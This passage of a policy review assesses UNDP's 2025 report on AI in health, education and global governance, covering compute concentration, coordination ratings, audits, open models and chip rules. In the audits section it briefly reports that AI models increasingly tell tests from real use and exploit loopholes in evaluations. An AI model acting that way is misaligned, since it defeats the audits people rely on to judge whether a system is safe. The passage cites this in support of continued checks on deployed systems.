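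The physicians gained only two points from using the chatbot, when simply accepting its answers would have gained them 16. If physicians and AI complemented each other, the pair should have done at least as well as the better of the two alone. UNDP cites the result as a caution in the text, but in a note it cites the same result, through a newspaper article, as a sign of AI's potential to improve diagnosis. Together, the two halves of the result imply that a physician's involvement can make the diagnosis worse, which UNDP doesn't address.

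There are good reasons not to conclude that clinics should do without physicians. Someone had already examined these patients and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a physician's work. Physicians might also do better with training. But AI models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so the problem is unlikely to have gone away. Where there is no physician, a health worker who follows a good model's advice may serve patients better than one who is told to rely on their own judgement.

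Later studies suggest that how people and AI divide the work matters more than whether they work together. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) used AI to sort breast scans by risk. Two radiologists usually read each scan, but in the AI group only one read the low-risk scans, while two still read the high-risk ones. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the reading workload by 44%. This is good for patients and overstretched radiologists, but part of the benefit came from replacing the second radiologist with AI.

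The most relevant evidence for poorer countries comes from Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an AI tool ran in the background and alerted clinicians to possible mistakes. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. The study didn't show that patients recovered better, and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study. Still, it supports UNDP's advice more directly than anything in the chapter. The clinics also had to actively encourage staff to use the tool, which supports UNDP's emphasis on training.

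Long-term reliance on AI may weaken doctors' skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, it matters most where power cuts and lapsed software licences are common, because staff there will often have to work without the tool. UNDP discusses overreliance in education but gives no comparable warning about clinical skills.

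### What could a poor country do with this advice?

The actionability test gives similar results for education and health:

| Recommendation | Actor | Instrument | Measurable result, date and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put learning before years of schooling | Implied: education ministries | Broad curriculum reform | None |
| Use AI to spread proven teaching methods | Implied: ministries and schools | Adaptive software and tutoring | None |
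| Use AI to extend scarce medical expertise | Health systems | Screening and diagnostic tools | None |
| Test AI, monitor bias and inform patients | Health organisations | Audits, accreditation and notices to patients | None |

The last recommendation is the most usable because a hospital could act on it without waiting for a national plan. The empty final column is harder to excuse in education than in health, because UNDP had a baseline of 4% of children with basic skills in low HDI countries and could have proposed a target. A cost estimate was also available. According to the analysis behind the 65-to-1 figure, reaching 90% of primary pupils in low- and lower-middle-income countries would cost about $7.6 billion a year, or roughly 6% more per pupil than governments already spend.

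UNDP also mentions shortages of teachers and health workers but doesn't say how large they are. A ministry needs those numbers to decide whether AI should support existing staff or fill in for missing staff.

The biggest omission is an order of priority. With $1 million, a low-income country could provide structured pedagogy to about 200,000 primary pupils at about $5 each, or tablets with adaptive software to about 40,000 at about $25 each. Each child with a tablet would learn more, but on the estimates above, structured pedagogy would produce more than twice as much learning in total. A phone-based tutor such as Rori, which costs around $5 per pupil, would do better still if it raised scores by more than 0.13 standard deviations, and the trial in Ghana reported 0.36. A larger trial, with a comparison group that gets the same amount of practice, would therefore be well worth funding.

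UNDP responds to the lack of detail by saying that everything depends on starting conditions. Where fewer than one pupil in 20 has basic skills, few people can question what a chatbot tells them. Many of the same countries have governments that are poorly prepared to use AI and economies that rely on a few commodities, so each weakness makes the others harder to fix. UNDP therefore advises poorer countries to avoid "vanity" AI projects, those with little connection to their existing industries and expertise. It recommends that they instead adapt widely available models to local needs and build their own only as far as their capabilities allow.

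This is sensible advice, and the laptop programmes show why it's needed. But the definition of a vanity project doesn't work well, because UNDP also wants countries to use AI to diversify, and suggests that Nigeria could do so through financial and business services. Diversifying means moving beyond what a country already specialises in, so a weak link to existing industries doesn't by itself show that a project is a waste. For schools and clinics, a better check would be what the same money would achieve without AI.

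## What does it say about AI governance, public interest AI and international cooperation?

A country that adapts an existing model, as UNDP advises poorer countries to do, still depends on whoever makes the model and owns the computers that run it. Chapter 5 of the report deals with that dependence. UNDP identifies three inputs to the supply of AI (computing power, talent and data) and finds that a few companies and countries hold most of each.

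UNDP attributes 60–95% of recent gains in AI performance to using more computing power. The amount used to train notable models has grown 4.7-fold a year since 2010, or about ten-billion-fold in 15 years. Nvidia dominates the market for advanced AI chips, and ASML effectively controls the market for the machines that make them. In March 2024 the United States had about half the world's data centres. Researchers elsewhere can in principle rent computing power over the internet, but only 5% of Africa's AI talent can get enough for complex tasks.

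The United States also attracts 60% of elite AI researchers (roughly the top 2%) and received about $70 billion of the $97 billion in AI investment that UNDP charts for 2024. Companies have also drawn talent away from universities. In 2022, 73% of new AI PhDs went into industry, up from 21% in 2004. These patterns can change. China now keeps 47% of the researchers it educates, up from 29% in 2019, and India keeps 20%, up from almost none.

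### One race or several?

UNDP wants people to stop talking about "an AI race". It describes a spectrum from an innovation race, in which rivals also collaborate, to an arms race, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It worries that believing in an arms race can create one, because governments that expect their rivals to neglect safety will neglect it themselves.

Whether that is right depends on how much a country gains from haste. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each choose to develop AI carefully or hastily. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are hasty. If only one is careful, it gets 0. If the hasty country gets 2 in that case, each will be careful as long as it expects the other to be, so changing expectations could change the outcome. But if the hasty country gets 4, each does better by being hasty, whatever the other does. Better language won't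 help then, and the countries would need a way to check on each other and penalise cheating. UNDP doesn't show which case is closer to reality.

### Where coordination helps most

For more specific guidance, UNDP turns to Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, who start from the point that international cooperation is costly and not every issue needs it. They assess nine policy areas against four reasons for states to work together:

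- Cross-border externalities are effects on people in other countries.
- Regulatory arbitrage means that companies move to wherever the rules are weakest.
- Uneven governance capacity means that some states can't oversee AI well on their own.
- Interoperability is the benefit of having standards that work together.

UNDP reproduces their ratings, which are low, mixed or high. The table below converts these to 0, 1 and 2, adds them up and ranks the areas by their totals. The last column gives the study's own overall rating:

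| Policy area | Externalities | Arbitrage | Uneven capacity | Interoperability | Total | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | High |
| Risk management protocols | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |
| Model evaluations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | High |
| Incident monitoring | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | High |
| Content provenance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | High |
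| Data provenance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Mixed |
| Chip distribution | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Mixed |
| Data privacy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Low |
| Bias mitigation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Low |

The case for international cooperation is strongest for oversight of compute providers, which the report's text misprints as "computer-provided oversight". Companies that rent out computing power might keep records of very large training runs and report them to regulators. All four reasons apply. A dangerous model trained in one country could harm people in another. A developer that one country's providers turn away could rent from a provider elsewhere. Many governments lack the staff to inspect a data centre, and a provider that operates in 30 countries would rather use one reporting form than a different one in each country.

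Bias mitigation, by contrast, gives countries little reason to cooperate. If a hiring program in Brazil treats some applicants unfairly, most of the harm falls on people in Brazil. The supplier can't avoid Brazilian law by moving its headquarters, as long as the law covers programs that Brazilian employers use. What counts as unfair also varies with a country's laws and social groups, so a common standard would gain little. Only the shortage of capable regulators gives some reason to cooperate.

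The low rating for bias is nonetheless doubtful, partly because of UNDP's own evidence. UNDP reports that generative AI learns from material that is about 90% English, and that multilingual models asked to express emotion respond as an American would be expected to. Every country that imports such a model also imports its bias. A small country may have to accept the product as it is because it lacks a large country's power to demand changes from a foreign supplier.

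The overall ratings follow the totals exactly, but the difference between "high" and "mixed" is small. Content provenance (establishing whether a picture or text came from AI) scores 6, and data provenance (tracing where training data came from) scores 5. If externalities counted double, the two would tie at 7. The case for coordinating on compute providers is therefore much more secure than the case for rating content provenance above data provenance.

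A high rating also shows only that coordination would be useful; governments may still fail to agree on it. Overseeing compute providers would require rival governments to share information about an industry they regard as strategic. Coordinating on content provenance may be easier because it can build on existing standards bodies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a worldwide network with shared databases for tracing AI-generated content, and cites the international standards organisations ISO and IEC as a model.

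*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the study's partners, advises governing the remaining four areas nationally or with less international involvement. This can help a foreign ministry with a small AI team decide which meetings to attend. But UNDP doesn't say which organisation should take on each of the other five areas. It lists the G7, the OECD and several UN and standards bodies, and suggests that a loose network may suit a fast-changing technology better than a central authority. On the actionability test, the advice identifies what to work on but not who should lead, by when or with what money.

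### Audits

The 2025 Human Development Report includes a proposal for auditing AI systems, made by a scientific panel of the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research organisation. An audit would check whether a system meets technical, social and ethical standards, and could also examine the data and labour behind it. The panel has published a review of current practice and an outline of a global protocol, which covers who does the audit, what they audit, which criteria and evidence they use, how they carry it out and what happens afterwards.

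Those headings are a good start for a government that wants to buy, say, a chatbot for pregnant women. The government would still have to decide whether the auditor may see the model itself or only its answers, which languages to test, how many dangerous answers are too many, and whether a failed audit cancels the contract. The panel's description in the report leaves these choices open. It also leaves open who pays the auditor, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient.

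The panel claims too much when it says audits can help guarantee that AI's benefits reach people equitably. An audit can show that a chatbot gives worse advice in Hausa than in English, but it doesn't fund a better Hausa version. The most capable models are also harder to audit. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A clean result before release is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and auditors need to keep checking systems once people are using them.

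### Public interest AI

UNDP's main answer to concentration is AI infrastructure that the public can use, meaning shared computing power, open source models and public datasets.

Sharing computers can save money. If 26 universities each need a hundred chips for two weeks a year, they could take turns with one set. UNDP mentions India's plan for a common computing facility for researchers and start-ups, and South Korea's National AI Computing Center, which has public and private funding. Neither country is short of AI talent, and the chapter doesn't say how low-income countries would finance or run a shared centre. Groups of neighbouring countries could finance and run one together, which would fit UNDP's advice to pool access to infrastructure.

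Open models have become a much stronger option since the report came out. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month delay hardly matters to most schools and clinics. The cost of the computers needed to run such a model is a bigger obstacle for them, which is one reason small language models remain attractive.

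Downloadable weights don't make a model fully open, though. A company can publish the weights (the model's parameters) while keeping the training data secret. Users can then adapt the model but can't fully check what went into it, and they still rely on the company to release the next version.

UNDP's general call for public datasets doesn't make an exception for data that needs a community owner who can set conditions. UNDP warns that technology companies often use data from Indigenous peoples without consent or payment. It praises Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that collects recordings through its own app to train language tools. If Te Hiku published those recordings for anyone to use, it would lose much of the control that makes it a good example.

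UNDP also recommends combining AI with digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for proving identity, making payments and exchanging records. In India, linking separate government records lets AI help farmers in their own languages to get insurance and subsidies. UNDP admits that research on how such systems and AI affect each other is limited. It also defines this infrastructure as publicly accountable but, oddly, gives Stripe, a private payments company, as an example. A loss of trust can do more damage when more people rely on one system. In 2025, false information about a rule for Pix, Brazil's instant payment platform, affected more than 9.4 million people.

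The recommendation on competition policy is less detailed. UNDP says well-designed policies can stop a few companies from capturing the gains from AI, but it doesn't choose between blocking mergers, breaking up companies and making them open their systems to rivals. Few national authorities could do much about the market power of Nvidia or ASML.

### What Current AI has done

UNDP's example of public interest AI is Current AI, a partnership that aims to open up datasets, promote open tools and support independent auditing. Its backers include the French government and Google. Current AI announced $400 million at its launch in Paris in February 2025, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, put its commitments at the same amount in July 2026. That is a substantial sum for a non-profit, but the planned budget of Stargate, the American data-centre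 project that UNDP describes, is 1,250 times as large.

Current AI has built an open-source AI device. *Making AI for everyone*, Current AI and Kalpa Impact's invitation to an event at India's AI summit in February 2026, describes Current AI's first collaborative product as a platform for local AI devices, with which communities can make private tools in their own languages. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* reports that Current AI developed the device with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, which supplied models for it. Digital India's *Making AI for Everyone* calls the device a prototype, so it is too early to judge whether it helps anyone.

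The device is a sensible use of limited money, because Current AI couldn't outspend the largest companies on a general-purpose model. Google's support is more awkward, because a company may gladly fund tools for languages it finds unprofitable but be less willing to fund anything that threatens its main business. UNDP doesn't discuss how such a partnership should protect its independence.

### The Global Digital Compact

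UNDP looks to the Global Digital Compact to give countries outside the AI industry a say in the rules for AI. The UN General Assembly adopted the Compact without a vote in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. UNDP says 193 countries signed it, but that is the number of UN member states, and none of them signed it. Countries sign treaties, which can be legally binding, whereas the Compact is a political commitment. Support wasn't unanimous. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last moment, and the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the change.

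The Compact has still led to more definite action than most of UNDP's own recommendations. It committed governments to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and the Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and assess evidence without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. On the actionability test, this part of the agenda has actors, an instrument and dates, but no measure of whether access to AI improves.

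Politics is the greater obstacle. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A health ministry can use the panel's findings even if the United States rejects them. But the dialogue can't do much about compute providers or advanced models without the United States, which has the most of both.

### Rules on access to chips

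The United States has meanwhile acted alone on computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

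This is the kind of regulatory arbitrage that Dennis and colleagues consider, and the American response is a form of compute-provider oversight. But the US government alone sets the terms, for its own strategic purposes, and data centres in other countries have to comply. A regional computing centre that wanted to cover its costs by renting substantial capacity to a Chinese company would need American permission for its chips.

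The rule could also affect the supply of open models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Countries that followed UNDP's advice and built on open models would then wait longer for improvements. American officials can reply that the same chips could strengthen a military rival. UNDP acknowledges this concern when it describes security motives, but doesn't weigh it against the benefits of wider access.

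### Advanced AI and the pace of development

UNDP does not propose licensing powerful models, limiting their capabilities or pausing development. Part of the reason appears in the foreword, where Steiner complains that public debate fixates on what AI might do in a distant future, utopian or dystopian, and so distracts people from choices they can make now. In Chapter 6, UNDP similarly asks that social goals guide AI research rather than "contested or speculative pursuits".

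That was a reasonable priority for a development agency in early 2025, but rules for the most advanced models have since become a practical question. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

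Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who sat on UNDP's advisory board, takes a position closer to the report's. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

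The two positions differ mainly on where to intervene. If a model could do serious damage before its release, or help build a far stronger one before outsiders had examined it, hospitals and power companies couldn't prepare in time, so a government would need the power to stop the training. If most harm comes from the way people use AI, stronger cyber defences and better public institutions will help whichever company makes the next model. The recent advances in mathematics show how fast capabilities can grow, but they don't show which position is right, because Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan already expect AI to do better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

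Both approaches have practical weaknesses. A 90-day wait is only as useful as the tests done during it, and Amodei's company might benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Resilience takes years to build, and the countries with the weakest institutions would take longest. But building resilience is the only part of either agenda that most governments could pursue alone, since very few have a leading AI company whose training they could block.

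UNDP had good reason to concentrate on institutions and use, but less reason to leave out advanced AI risk altogether, since the ratings it reproduces put risk management protocols among the areas where coordination helps most. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, but that most such efforts were still voluntary. UNDP could have asked governments to agree on "if-then" commitments, under which a developer must add a specified safeguard if tests find a specified dangerous ability. Such a rule doesn't require forecasting when a model will develop that ability, so it avoids the speculation that UNDP objects to.
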